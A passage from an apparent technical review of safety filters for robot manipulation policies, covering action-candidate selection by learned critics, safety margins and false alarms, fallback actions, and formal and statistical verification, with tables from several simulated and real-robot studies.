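On a separate test set, the network let through 2.0% of the invalid chunks and rejected 4.9% of the valid ones. These figures are pooled, like critic A's AUROC. The robot experiments test selection more directly. Over four sets of LIBERO tasks with 10,000 episodes each, using the network raised the average success rate from 30.8% to 37.6%. Choosing randomly among the candidates gave no consistent improvement, so the network must have used some information about the action. Sun and colleagues do not report how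 often the robot collided with anything or dropped an object, so the effect on safety is unknown.

### Choosing with perfect predictions

*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) directly tests selecting actions for safety. It begins with the best possible predictor, a simulated robot's filter that can copy the simulator's exact state and try an action in the copy to see the outcome.

The policy proposes a chunk of ten actions, the robot executes the first five, and the policy proposes again. Each proposal is one decision. Different random noise gives 16 candidate chunks per decision, and the first is the nominal chunk, which the robot would execute without a filter. An episode is unsafe if any of the following happens:

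- An object that is not part of the task moves more than 5 millimetres.
- A contact force exceeds 200 newtons.
- The arm collides with itself.
- A carried object tilts more than 15 degrees, or 30 degrees on LIBERO-10.

The filter first simulates the nominal chunk and executes it if nothing goes wrong. Otherwise, it simulates the other 15 and picks the one with the fewest violations. If all 16 are unsafe, it also tries two fallbacks. One lifts the gripper by about 2 centimetres, and the other also moves it about 1 centimetre away from the nearest object that is not part of the task.

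Bolla ran each episode with and without the filter, using the same starting layout and noise. The tests covered π0.5, π0-FAST (a version of π0 that outputs action tokens) and SmolVLA, a small open model. LIBERO-Plus adds disturbances to the LIBERO tasks, and RoboCasa simulates household tasks.

| Policy | Benchmark | Pairs of episodes | Made safe / made unsafe | Gain in safety rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
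| π0.5 | LIBERO-Spatial | 400 | 46 / 0 | 11.5 |
| π0.5 | LIBERO-10 | 200 | 50 / 3 | 23.5 |
| π0-FAST | LIBERO-Spatial | 500 | 64 / 1 | 12.6 |
| π0-FAST | LIBERO-10 | 500 | 122 / 7 | 23.0 |
| SmolVLA | LIBERO-Spatial | 500 | 74 / 0 | 14.8 |
| π0.5 | LIBERO-Plus-Spatial | 210 | 33 / 0 | 15.7 |
| π0.5 | LIBERO-Plus-10 | 210 | 55 / 1 | 25.7 |
| π0.5 | RoboCasa, three tasks | 107 | 33 / 0 | 30.8 |

With the filter, π0.5's safety rate on LIBERO-10 rose from 70.5% to 94.0%, while its success rate fell from 88.0% to 83.0%. The share of episodes that were both safe and successful rose from 62.0% to 81.5%, so the filter was worthwhile there despite the lower success rate. It chose a chunk other than the nominal one at only 4.9% of decisions. The RoboCasa result is weaker evidence, because one task accounts for 24 of the 33 rescued episodes and π0.5 rarely succeeds at two of the three tasks.

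### What the learned critics could tell apart

Bolla then trained six critics to predict whether a candidate would cause a violation within its ten steps. The simulator labelled all 16 candidates at each of 46,202 decisions. Five critics received the candidate along with exact object positions, images or the policy's internal features. The sixth received only the state, like critic A in the invented example.

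On new layouts, the five critics that took the candidate action as input had pooled AUROCs of 0.778 to 0.864. The critic without that input also reached 0.864. The action input therefore did not improve the pooled AUROC, which measured how well the critics separated dangerous situations from safe ones.

Bolla tested the five critics on 289 contested decisions, meaning those with both safe and unsafe candidates. Their within-decision AUROC was only 0.551 to 0.560, so given one candidate of each kind, they scored the safe one higher about 56% of the time. Exact object positions did not improve the ranking, and neither did training a critic specifically to rank candidates. A hand-written rule that preferred action chunks with more clearance from other objects did no better.

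At contested decisions where the nominal chunk was unsafe, the best critic picked a safe candidate 56% of the time, compared with 39% for a random choice and 100% for the exact simulator.

Models that predict the future did no better than the critics. A network that predicted object positions reached a within-decision AUROC of 0.571, and a latent world model of the kind used in latent safety filters scored 0.46 and 0.45 on the two sets of tasks. Cosmos Policy, a video model adapted for robot control, predicted where disturbed objects would end up with a median error of 6.5 millimetres, while predicting that nothing would move gave an error of 5.8 millimetres.

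### The effect of a few millimetres

The candidates all come from one policy in one state, so they tend to be similar, and a small difference can decide whether the arm brushes a bowl. Bolla tested how precise a predictor has to be by adding random errors to the object positions that the simulator-based filter used.

As errors grew, the filter became worse at choosing safe actions well before it became worse at detecting danger. On recorded decisions from LIBERO-Spatial, with a median error of 2.35 millimetres, it still recognised unsafe nominal chunks with an AUROC of 0.95. But it picked a safe alternative in only 61% of contested decisions, down from 100%, compared with 28% for random choice. For violations that involve pushed objects, this share fell halfway to chance at an error of about 1.6 millimetres on LIBERO-Spatial and 3.3 on LIBERO-10. These estimates are rough because they rest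 on 18 and 12 decisions, respectively.

When the filter controlled the robot, a median error of 3.18 millimetres removed 70% of the safety gain on LIBERO-Spatial and 34% on LIBERO-10. Part of this loss occurs because, if an error makes an object appear to have already moved more than 5 millimetres, the filter treats the 5-millimetre rule as broken and raises no new alarm about it. Without this effect, the losses were 39% and 21%.

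A developer can't judge a camera-based estimator by its median error alone. One such estimator had a median error of 0.56 millimetres for objects that were not part of the task, but one error in ten exceeded 3.4 millimetres. The safety gain with this estimator was 6.5 points smaller than with artificial errors of nearly the same median. The estimator was also much less accurate for the objects the robot was handling, and at a quarter of decisions its errors made it look as if a rule had already been broken.

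### When none of the candidates is safe

Better scores cannot help if none of the policy's candidate actions is safe. When π0.5's nominal action chunk was unsafe, none of 64 candidates was safe in 43% of decisions on LIBERO-Spatial and 44% on LIBERO-10. Increasing the number of candidates from 16 to 64 reduced the number of decisions without a safe candidate by only a quarter.

The robot often had a safe option that the policy failed to propose. Bolla tested different remedies on 106 decisions where all 16 candidates were unsafe. Drawing new samples produced a safe candidate in 6% of cases. Holding the arm still before drawing them raised this to 66%, and moving the arm first raised it to 76%.

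This is why the two fallbacks matter so much. Bolla ran the filter for π0.5 with each of its parts removed:

| Filter | Safety gain, LIBERO-Spatial | Safety gain, LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates and fallbacks | 11.5 points | 23.5 points |
| Candidates only | about 6 points | about 14 points |
| Fallbacks only | about 11 points | about 20 points |

The fallback-only version simulates the nominal chunk and, if that is unsafe, up to two lifting motions, without comparing the policy's candidates. It recovers most of the safety gain, although task success on LIBERO-10 falls by 7 points instead of 5. Ranking the candidates adds little to safety once a simple fallback is available, at least for this policy on these tasks.

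This comparison might be easier for a learned critic, because lifting the gripper differs more from the nominal chunk than another sample does. But the filter in this test still used exact simulation. A learned critic would have to predict correctly both that the nominal chunk is unsafe and that the lift is safer.

### How much weight the study can bear

This is a workshop paper by a single independent researcher, and all of its results come from simulation. The filter needs a simulator that can restore its state exactly, and exact restoration failed on two other benchmarks. The filter is also too slow for a real robot, because it takes 5 to 8 seconds when the nominal chunk is unsafe, while the robot executes each decision in a quarter of a second. A real robot's simulator would also have errors in properties other than position, such as friction. On LIBERO-10, a 10% error in friction harmed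 the choice of action more than a position error of 9 millimetres.

The strongest reason to be cautious about the negative result is the limited training data. A critic can learn to rank safe against unsafe candidates only from contested decisions, which made up just 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions (3.6%) and all came from one policy. When Bolla retrained critics with a quarter of the contested decisions and then with all of them, the within-decision ranking improved slightly, but the share of safe choices did not change detectably. Giving the contested decisions more weight did not measurably help either.

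*DiVeR* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method for this problem that gives more weight to states where the policy's sampled actions differ widely, because the choice matters most there. The method improved task success over other learned scoring models in simulation and on real robots. Bolla did not test it for safety.

The critics were also trained on yes-or-no labels covering half a second rather than on worst margins. Training on worst margins would give different targets to a chunk that pushed a bowl 4.9 millimetres and one that never came near it, which might help a critic rank similar actions. The study does not test this.

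### Evidence for and against

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses a world model that predicts changes in a compressed form of the robot's camera images and estimates the probability of a collision. In the pooled results on LIBERO tasks, the model's AUROC was 0.88 with the candidate action as an input and 0.84 without it, so most of the score came from the situation, as Bolla also found.

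Zhong and colleagues also ran tests with the robot in control, using 600 simulated episodes of each method on LIBERO-10, and the results seem to suggest the opposite. The learned ranking considers predicted progress and uncertainty as well as risk. The shield is a hand-written check of geometry, speed and stopping distance, with its own fallbacks.

| Method | Success rate | Episodes with a collision |
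|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% |
| Learned ranking, no shield | 59% | 9% |
| Shield, no ranking | 55% | 4% |
| Shield, random candidate | 31% | 7% |
| Shield and ranking | 62% | 3% |

The ranking halved the collision rate, a difference too large to be chance. But the researchers didn't test choosing a candidate at random without the shield, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the scores. They also planned to compare the ranking with the candidates' true outcomes, which would have tested the choice directly, but did not do so. All three researchers work for the company that developed the system, and some of their other figures are doubtful. For example, they set each method's threshold to catch 90% of collisions, yet report that random scores missed 88%.

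With the shield in place, adding the ranking reduced collisions only from 4% to 3%, which could be chance, while success rose by 7 points. As in Bolla's result with fallbacks, the ranking added little to safety when another mechanism already handled the dangerous cases.

The variety of the candidates may explain why ranking seems to work in some systems and not in others. Bolla's candidates were samples from one policy, while Zhong and colleagues also drew from a motion planner and a library of skills. In V-GPS, some of the gain came from keeping the gripper closed until the object was over its target, and an open gripper is easy to tell from a closed one. The barrier-style filter that stopped a real arm from spilling sweets chose among blends of the nominal action and the fallback, which cover a wide range of movements. Researchers could test this explanation by labeling policy samples,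 blends and fallbacks at the same decisions and measuring how well one critic ranks each group.

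## Interventions, task completion and safety margins

Even with perfect predictions, Bolla's filter lowered π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-10 by five percentage points, though it made many more episodes safe. A learned critic adds its own errors, which the designer controls mainly through the safety margin ε.

### How small error rates add up

A filter gives a false alarm when it rejects an action that would have kept the robot in the safe set. It misses when it approves an action that leads to an irrecoverable state. Both errors were common in the Safe Grab test by Tabbara and colleagues.

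Raising ε makes misses rarer and false alarms more common, so the safety rate and the intervention rate usually both rise. The success rate rises while the extra rejections prevent accidents that would have ended the task, but falls once most of those rejections are false alarms.

Because a robot makes many decisions in each episode, even a low error rate matters. Suppose a filter wrongly rejects 1% of safe actions, an episode has 200 decisions, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is

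1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87%

To interrupt only 5% of episodes, the filter could give just one false alarm in about 3,900 decisions.

A hypothetical critic shows how quickly ε changes these figures. It scores actions in centimetres of clearance, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. Each episode contains 200 safe actions with a true score of 3 and one dangerous action with a true score of −0.5:

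| ε | Chance of missing the dangerous action | False alarms per safe action | Episodes with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 31% | 0.13% | 24% |
| 1 cm | 7% | 2.3% | 99% |
| 2 cm | 0.6% | 16% | 100% |

No setting works well here. The designer needs a more accurate critic, or a fallback that makes false alarms cheap.

Real errors are rarely independent, because a critic that misjudges a scene usually does so for several decisions in a row. If the 1% of false alarms come in runs of 20, an episode has only ten chances for a run to occur, and the filter interrupts 10% of episodes instead of 87%. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines the intervention rate as an average over all steps and episodes, which is the same in both cases. It is therefore useful to also report the share of episodes with at least one intervention.

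The intervention rate also depends on where the robot spends its time. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), a filter changed a human operator's commands in 8% of control cycles in one configuration and 27% in another. According to the paper, this doesn't establish a difference in difficulty, because the robot's position and the time it spent near the boundary also varied.

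If the filter misses a dangerous action, the robot can end up in a state it cannot recover from. A positive ε helps because the filter starts rejecting actions while the robot can still recover, so a single error at that stage does no harm. Deadlocks make misses more likely. If a policy proposes the same dangerous action 20 times and the filter has an independent 2% chance of missing it each time, the robot will execute it in about a third of cases.

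### What a false alarm costs

At the 1% false-alarm rate above, false alarms ruin about 10% of episodes if each one has a 5% chance of ruining the task, and 63% if each has a 50% chance. That chance depends largely on the fallback.

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, measured the effects of the margin and the fallback separately. In their simulation, a robot controlled by the OpenVLA model carried objects past a battery, and a conductive object could cause a short circuit if it came close to both terminals at once. The filter predicted the object's position three steps ahead and rejected actions that would bring it within a set margin.

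The researchers first ran the policy without a filter and counted the actions that each rule would have rejected. A rule that kept the object away from each terminal would have rejected 10.9% of actions at a margin of 20 millimetres and 41.9% at 40 millimetres. A rule that only kept the object from being close to both terminals at once would have rejected 0.2% and 3.7% at the same margins. But when the researchers varied the margin separately for each rule, both rules offered almost the same trade-off between success and hazard, so comparing them at one shared margin would have been misleading.

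The choice of fallback made a larger difference. With the same rule and margin, holding still gave a success rate 28 to 30 percentage points lower than retreating, with no less hazard. Holding still probably causes more deadlocks because the policy receives nearly the same observation again. Two gentler fallbacks, which searched for a safe action close to the proposed one, left considerably more hazard than retreating.

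### Counting episodes that are both safe and successful

Reporting the success rate next to the safety rate makes it possible to spot a robot that merely stands still, but researchers cannot work out from the two rates how many episodes are both safe and successful. They have to count those episodes directly. If a robot succeeds in half of its episodes and is safe in half of them, the share that are both could be anything from 0%, if the safe episodes are exactly the failures, to 50%, if they are exactly the successes.

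In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked each recorded episode of 24 policies on existing simulated benchmarks for up to eight kinds of violation, using limits much like Bolla's. Fifteen policies had an average success rate above 90% on LIBERO, yet 18 to 28% of their episodes contained a violation. On the kitchen tasks of RoboCasa-365, 38 to 56% of the successful episodes contained one.

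The published rates are enough to work out all four possible outcomes. The first two policies ran on LIBERO and the last two on RoboCasa-365:

| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58.6% | 10.8% | 18.8% | 11.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 70.2% | 24.0% | 1.8% | 4.0% |
| GigaWorld-Policy | 23.1% | 20.0% | 28.9% | 28.0% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 44.2% | 37.7% | 5.9% | 12.2% |

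OpenVLA has a higher safety rate than GR00T N1.7 (77.4% against 72.0%), but it failed the task in almost a quarter of its safe episodes. The two RoboCasa policies have nearly equal safety rates, but one completes tasks safely about twice as often as the other. Safe success shouldn't replace the safety rate, though, because GR00T N1.7 has more safe successes than OpenVLA but also causes more violations.

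Inaction can also hide an improvement in safety. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5 on simulated household tasks before and after fine-tuning it on safe demonstrations. Before fine-tuning, the robot engaged with the task's objects in only 41% of episodes and broke a safety rule in 54% of those, so its safety rate over all episodes was 78%. Afterwards, it engaged in 84% of episodes and broke a rule in 21% of those, so its safety rate was 82%. The overall rate rose by only four points because the robot engaged about twice as often, even though its rate of violations when it engaged fell by more than half.

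In SafeVLA-Bench, 58% of failed episodes contained a safety violation, compared with 22% of successful ones. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) similarly found that weaker models fail more dangerously.

A yes-or-no count of violations doesn't distinguish a contact of 201 newtons from one of 500 when the limit is 200. Fan and colleagues therefore also score the worst violation in each episode, from 0 at the limit to 1 at twice the limit, so a contact of 300 newtons scores 0.5. On RoboCasa-365, π0 had the fewest unsafe successes of nine policies but the highest average severity.

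Some of their results suggest that enforcing such limits with a filter could be difficult. When the task was to move an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful episode of every policy contained a violation. A filter with the same limits could therefore block the task at any ε, although a solution without violations may exist. On LIBERO, excessive forces also typically lasted only one control step, with little gradual buildup. A filter has to predict the contact, because it would react too late if it waited for the measured force to approach its limit.

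### Geometric filters on SafeLIBERO

Some filters calculate the distance to obstacles instead of using a learned safety score. AEGIS, the filter from *VLSA*, uses a vision-language model at the start of an episode to identify the object most likely to be in the way. It locates that object with depth cameras, encloses the object and the gripper in ellipsoids, and uses a barrier function to keep the ellipsoids apart.

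The results for AEGIS in the section on constrained decoding came from tests in which the gripper could move but not rotate. When it could also rotate, the filter raised the share of collision-free episodes from 17.1% to 68.9% and the success rate from 57.8% to 67.5%. On the long tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

*VLSA* proves that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the system identifies the right object and the ellipsoids fully enclose both bodies. The remaining collisions occurred mainly because the system chose the wrong object or misjudged its position or size. Parts of the arm that the filter doesn't model also hit things occasionally.

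The barrier calculation takes 0.36 milliseconds per step, but AEGIS is this fast partly because it identifies the obstacle just once. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this limitation with a filter called KNOWS, which updates the positions of all objects at every step. To distinguish the object the robot should grasp from those it should avoid, KNOWS reads one of the policy's attention heads, a component whose weights show which parts of the image influence the action. The filter treats the object with the most attention relative to its size as the target and everything else as an obstacle. If no object clearly stands out by this measure, it treats all of them as obstacles.

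The researchers added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO and compared KNOWS with a filter that, like AEGIS, locates one obstacle at the start. They gave that filter the obstacle's exact initial position. These are averages over the four groups of tasks:

| Filter | Obstacles | Collisions | Success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Still | 82.3% | 56.4% | 15.8% |
| Located once | Still | 20.8% | 70.4% | 59.4% |
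| KNOWS | Still | 27.4% | 69.3% | 56.8% |
| None | Moving | 76.3% | 69.4% | 21.4% |
| Located once | Moving | 70.8% | 63.5% | 25.5% |
| KNOWS | Moving | 26.9% | 69.1% | 55.8% |

With moving obstacles, KNOWS barely changes the success rate but raises safe success from 21.4% to 55.8%. The paper's headline claim of a 43% improvement is the percentage-point difference in collision rates between KNOWS and the other filter. On the long tasks, KNOWS lowers success at every level of difficulty, for example from 63.5% to 45.5% with moving obstacles.

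### When a correct intervention ruins the task

AEGIS has the same problem that stalled the arm with the bag of sweets. After avoiding an obstacle, the gripper may be at a height that rarely appears in the policy's training data, and the policy can't get back to its task. The intervention was necessary, so a more accurate critic would also have intervened. SafeDec's hard masks also lowered PoliFormer's success rate by 4 to 9.5 points while enforcing every rule.

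One remedy is to train the policy on more of the states that a filter might push the robot into. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a real Franka arm that had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer. An obstacle blocked the direct route in every test episode, and the filter followed the AEGIS design.

The researchers fine-tuned two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on 200 demonstrations per task. The first 50 always took the direct route. The other 150 were of one of three kinds:

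- Nominal demonstrations also took the direct route.
- Diverse demonstrations took curved or sideways routes, with no obstacle in the way.
- Avoidance demonstrations went over or around an obstacle on either side.

Without the filter, the policies trained on nominal demonstrations collided in every episode. With the filter, no policy collided in any of the 240 episodes in the main test. The table shows success rates over 20 episodes each:

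| Added demonstrations | Filter | Sponge, π0.5 | Sponge, GR00T | Drawer, π0.5 | Drawer, GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | No | 30% | 35% | 45% | 70% |
| Nominal | Yes | 5% | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| Diverse | Yes | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Avoidance | Yes | 75% | 75% | 90% | 90% |

With nominal data, the filter made π0.5 safe, but it succeeded in only 1 of 20 trials. Diverse data restored its success without anyone having to stage obstacles. The increase from 1 success to 13 or 15 is far too large to be chance, but most differences between diverse and avoidance data are too small to distinguish from chance.

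The variety of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. With 50 additional demonstrations instead of 150, π0.5 still succeeded in 50% of sponge episodes with diverse data and 60% with avoidance data. It also transferred what it had learned from the sponge task to the drawer task, closing the drawer in 65% of episodes after training on 100 avoidance demonstrations for the sponge and 100 nominal ones for the drawer.

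Huang and colleagues explain the gain by how closely the demonstrations match where the filtered robot spends its time. Suppose the filtered robot is off the direct route 60% of the time, while nominal demonstrations are off it 10% of the time and diverse ones 70%. A mix of 50 nominal and 150 diverse demonstrations of equal length is off the route 55% of the time, which is much closer to 60% than the 10% from nominal demonstrations alone. The researchers prove that adding demonstrations always improves this match if the new ones resemble the filtered robot's behaviour more than the nominal ones do. The proof covers only which states appear in the data, so it doesn't guarantee that the policy will succeed in them.

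π0.5 still needed the filter after training on the demonstrations. Without it, the policy avoided collisions in 80% of sponge episodes after diverse training and 65% after avoidance training. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50% and 35%. The tests did not measure whether diverse training makes a policy worse when the direct route is clear, because that route was always blocked.

### Training the policy together with the filter

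The policies in that study learned by imitation and ran with the filter only at deployment. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy need not lose any performance if it learns by trial and error with the filter already in place.

The proof concerns the ideal filter from the first section, which overrides an action only if it could take the robot out of the full safe set. This filter never changes the actions of a safe policy, so the best safe policy is still available to a robot that trains with it. The robot also executes only safe actions, whatever a policy proposes. The best result a robot can achieve with the filter is therefore the same as the best result of any safe policy.

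The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Such an ideal filter exists, and the robot uses the same one in training and deployment.
- Every training episode starts in the safe set.
- The physics and the rewards don't change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- The learning algorithm converges to the best policy in the filtered environment, which may take unlimited training.

The robot is compared with the best safe policy, so it can still do worse than it would if it were allowed to break the rules. A positive ε also violates the first assumption, because the filter then rejects some safe actions. If the task requires one of those actions, the robot can't learn to complete it, however long it trains.

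The theorem doesn't guarantee a low intervention rate either. The reward depends on the executed action, so a policy that proposes a dangerous action and relies on the filter to replace it can score as well as one that proposes the safe action itself. Such a policy would be risky with a learned filter that sometimes misses dangerous actions.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in two tasks, training each method five times. One filter used a learned safety score. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback, and approved the action only if the car came to a safe stop. With the simulating filter, the car had no safety violations during training. With the learned filter it had some, but fewer than with two unfiltered methods. Final performance with either filter matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods. In the task of driving fast around a circle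 between walls, the car also learned faster with the simulating filter, probably because it lost less time to crashes.

Together with Huang and colleagues' results, this suggests that much of the drop in task success occurs because policies were trained without the filter's corrections. But 100,000 practice steps are easy to run with a simulated car, and the experiments don't show whether the approach would work for a large VLA on a real arm.

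### Delay as part of the margin

A filter evaluates the state its sensors last reported, but the robot has moved by the time its motors respond. If the braking car travels at 20 metres per second and its filter uses a state that is 0.1 seconds old, the car is 2 metres closer to the wall than that state indicates. Its true score is therefore 2 metres lower than the filter calculates, so ε has to be at least 2 metres to cover the delay alone.

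The designer should base the safety margin on the longest delay, not the average. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, each control cycle was supposed to last 20 milliseconds, but the work in it took about 9 on average and up to 36.8. A tool moving at half a metre per second would travel 4.5 millimetres in the average time and 18 in the longest. KNOWS takes 49.3 milliseconds on average out of the 50 available, so even small variations would make some cycles late. The policy needs another 30 milliseconds per step on average, which fits only if it runs in parallel with the filter.

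Many critics produce scores that aren't distances, so speed and delay can't be converted directly into a margin. In that case, the designer can take recorded episodes and score each action twice, once with the current state and once with the state from d seconds earlier, where d is the longest delay:

delay margin = largest value of Q(x at time t − d, u) − Q(x at time t, u)

A single outlier can make this margin very large. Predicting the current state from the old one before scoring the action reduces the problem, and so does moving more slowly.

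### Choosing ε from held-out episodes

The studies above don't offer a general procedure for choosing ε, and Sue and colleagues simply searched over settings for theirs. The results suggest the following steps:

1. Fix the policy, the critic, the fallback and the definition of failure. Changing any of them can change the best ε.
2. Collect starting situations that the critic's training did not include, with enough dangerous ones among them. Keep some aside for a final check.
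3. Run the unfiltered policy from the remaining situations and record the critic's scores. For each candidate ε, count how many actions the filter would have rejected, and whether it would have rejected one before each accident while the fallback could still have prevented it. This rules out clearly unsuitable values. It can't predict success, because the robot would have taken a different path after the first intervention.
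4. Run the robot with the filter at the values that are left, using the same starting situations for each. Give the filter observations that are as old as the longest measured delay, so that the results already include its effect. If this isn't possible, add the delay margin afterwards.
5. Set the highest acceptable violation rate. Among the values of ε that meet it, choose the one with the most safe successes.
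6. Test that value once on the situations kept aside, because the best of several settings usually owes part of its result to luck.

Suppose step 4 gives these results, with 300 episodes for each value:

| ε | Unsafe episodes | Safe successes | Safe but unfinished | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 36 (12%) | 82% | 6% | 1% |
| 2 cm | 9 (3%) | 88% | 9% | 4% |
| 4 cm | 3 (1%) | 80% | 19% | 11% |
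| 8 cm | 3 (1%) | 45% | 54% | 35% |

A margin of 2 centimetres gives the most safe successes. Its 9 violations in 300 episodes would just meet a 3% limit on the violation rate, but at 95% confidence they are compatible with a true rate of up to 5%. A margin of 4 centimetres is the better choice under that limit, because its 3 violations are compatible with a true rate of at most 2.6%. Shorter tests leave much more uncertainty, and even 20 episodes without a violation are compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

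Raising ε to 8 centimetres prevents no further violations in this example. The remaining violations probably have a cause that a margin can't fix, such as an object that the cameras don't detect.

Unlike a verified filter, a filter with ε chosen this way needs retesting whenever the developer replaces the policy, because the new policy may take the robot into situations where the critic makes larger errors.

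## Proving or calibrating a learned safety filter

Testing a filter shows how it behaved in the tested episodes. A guarantee also covers untested situations, so it needs explicit terms: what counts as failure, where the robot may start, how the robot and the people around it can move, which policy and fallback are running, and how long the guarantee holds. It must also be clear whether the guarantee is a proof, which covers every case within those terms, or a statistical guarantee, which allows a small share of failures.

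A low training error neither proves a learned safety filter safe nor calibrates it, because an average can hide rare, large mistakes. Suppose a critic is exact except for one state-action pair in 10,000, which it scores 1 metre too high. Its mean squared error is only 0.0001, but if those pairs lie just in front of a wall, the filter allows actions that crash the robot.

The training target also contains the critic's own score for the next state, so small errors can add up from step to step. With γ = 0.99, a critic whose scores are all within 1 centimetre of their targets can still be wrong by up to 1 metre. Because of the discount, even a critic with no error can give a safe score to an action that makes a crash unavoidable.

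### Two conditions that make a filter safe

Li and colleagues don't try to prove that a Q-function is correct. They check two weaker conditions that are enough to make the filter safe. Their signs are the reverse of those used so far, so a negative Q means safe and a positive h means a violation:

1. If Q(x, u) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0.
2. If Q(x, u) ≤ 0, then some action u′ in the next state x′ has Q(x′, u′) ≤ 0.

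Under the first condition, the filter accepts actions only in states that are not failures. Under the second, every accepted action leads to a state where the filter accepts at least one action. A robot that starts in a state with an accepted action and takes only accepted actions therefore never fails, even if the scores are far from the true values.

The cart critic with γ = 0.8 breaks the second condition, and holding speed 3 metres from the wall at 2 metres per second is a counterexample. With the signs reversed, that action scores −0.26, so the filter accepts it. It leaves the cart 1 metre from the wall at the same speed, where every action scores +0.30 and the filter accepts none of them.

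A filter that rejects every action satisfies both conditions, because they only restrict accepted actions. Researchers therefore have to report how often a verified filter accepts actions.

### Searching for counterexamples

Random tests can miss a counterexample, so Li and colleagues use a solver that covers the whole range of states and actions. Their network consists of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A mixed-integer program represents each unit's two modes with a variable that is either 0 or 1 and describes the rest of the network with equations.

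For the first condition, the solver searches for a state x and action u with Q(x, u) ≤ 0 and h(x) > 0. If it proves that none exists, the condition holds everywhere in the range.

The second condition is harder to check because it depends on the best action in the next state. A trained policy network proposes that action. If the proposed action is acceptable, then an acceptable action exists, so the check never passes a filter that violates the condition. But it can reject a good filter if the network proposes an unacceptable action when an acceptable one exists.

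When the search finds a counterexample, further training raises the score of that state-action pair until the filter rejects it. If the pair broke the second condition, training also lowers the best score in the next state. The search and the training alternate until no counterexamples remain. Early rounds use a faster, less thorough search, and the solver does the final check.

These repairs can make a network reject more and more actions until it accepts almost nothing. Li and colleagues reduce the problem with a network that multiplies features of the state by features of the action. For example, suppose a car can steer left (−1) or right (+1) and an obstacle is on the left (−1) or right (+1). The product of the two numbers is positive exactly when the car steers towards the obstacle. An ordinary ReLU network has to approximate such products with many linear pieces.

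In the new network, one branch turns the state into a vector of eight numbers, and another turns the state and action into a second vector of eight. The score is the dot product of the two vectors.

The researchers tested both kinds of network on four simulated systems. The table shows the share of state-action pairs that the verified filter accepts:

| System | Ordinary network | Multiplying network |
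|---|---|---|
| Double integrator, like the cart | 0% | 53% |
| Double integrator in two dimensions | 0% | 47% |
| Unicycle | 0% | 69% |
| Two-joint robot arm | 0% | 50% |

The verified filters are still more cautious than necessary. For the first system, the verified set is smaller than the exact safe set, and the accepted share was 78% before the final verification. The size of the ordinary network is unclear, because the paper reports 6,144 parameters but the layers it describes would have about 1,300.

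### Why the proofs don't reach large robot models

The four systems have only three to six input variables, counting states and actions together, while the critic for written constraints takes 2,048 numbers as input. The multiplying network has 2,560 parameters and 128 hidden units. Each ReLU unit can double the number of cases the solver has to consider, so this network allows up to 2¹²⁸ cases, although a solver can rule out most of them without checking each one.

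The solver also needs the system's exact dynamics to calculate the next state. The finished filter can run without a model, but the proof holds only for the model the solver used, just as SafeDec's guarantee holds only under its assumed dynamics. For a camera-based critic, the solver would need a learned world model, and the proof would not cover that model's errors.

Some much larger systems are easier to verify. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) reports formal certificates for a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. The method requires monotone dynamics, in which starting with higher values never leads to lower values later, and raising any value in an unsafe state must leave it unsafe. Under these assumptions, a finite number of checks at the boundary is enough. Traffic congestion can meet them, because adding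 cars to a jammed road doesn't clear it. A robot arm among obstacles generally doesn't, because increasing a joint angle can move the gripper into an obstacle or past it.

### Counting failures

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, use random tests to bound the failure rate. Their candidate safe set contains every state whose learned value is above a threshold. They draw N states from it at random, simulate the learned safety policy from each, and count the failures k. With confidence 1 − β, the policy fails from at most a share p of the candidate set if

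Σ C(N, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to k

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true failure rate is p. If that probability is tiny, the true rate is almost certainly lower than p. The same formula gives the confidence limits in the previous section, such as 2.6% for 3 violations in 300 episodes.

If no run fails, the condition becomes (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ β. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%, a developer needs 0.99ᴺ ≤ 0.05, which takes 299 runs without a failure. A limit of 0.1% takes 2,995 runs, and 0.01% takes 29,956. At one minute per run, 29,956 runs take almost three weeks of continuous testing, so limits this strict usually require a simulator.

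If one of the 299 runs fails, the limit rises to 1.6%. A developer who expects a failure can plan 473 runs, which support the 1% limit if no more than one fails. The number of runs has to be fixed in advance, because adding runs until the result looks good enough makes the stated confidence too high.

The required number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of state variables, which makes the method practical for large critics. Lin and Bansal applied it to three simulated cars that have to avoid each other, a system with nine state variables. The safety policy failed in 731 of 3,684,118 runs. With 90% confidence, it is therefore safe when starting from at least 99.979% of the states in the candidate set.

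An earlier version of the method could only certify sets in which no test run failed. Allowing some failures made the certified set about 45% larger but lowered the certified safety level from 99.999% to 99.974%.

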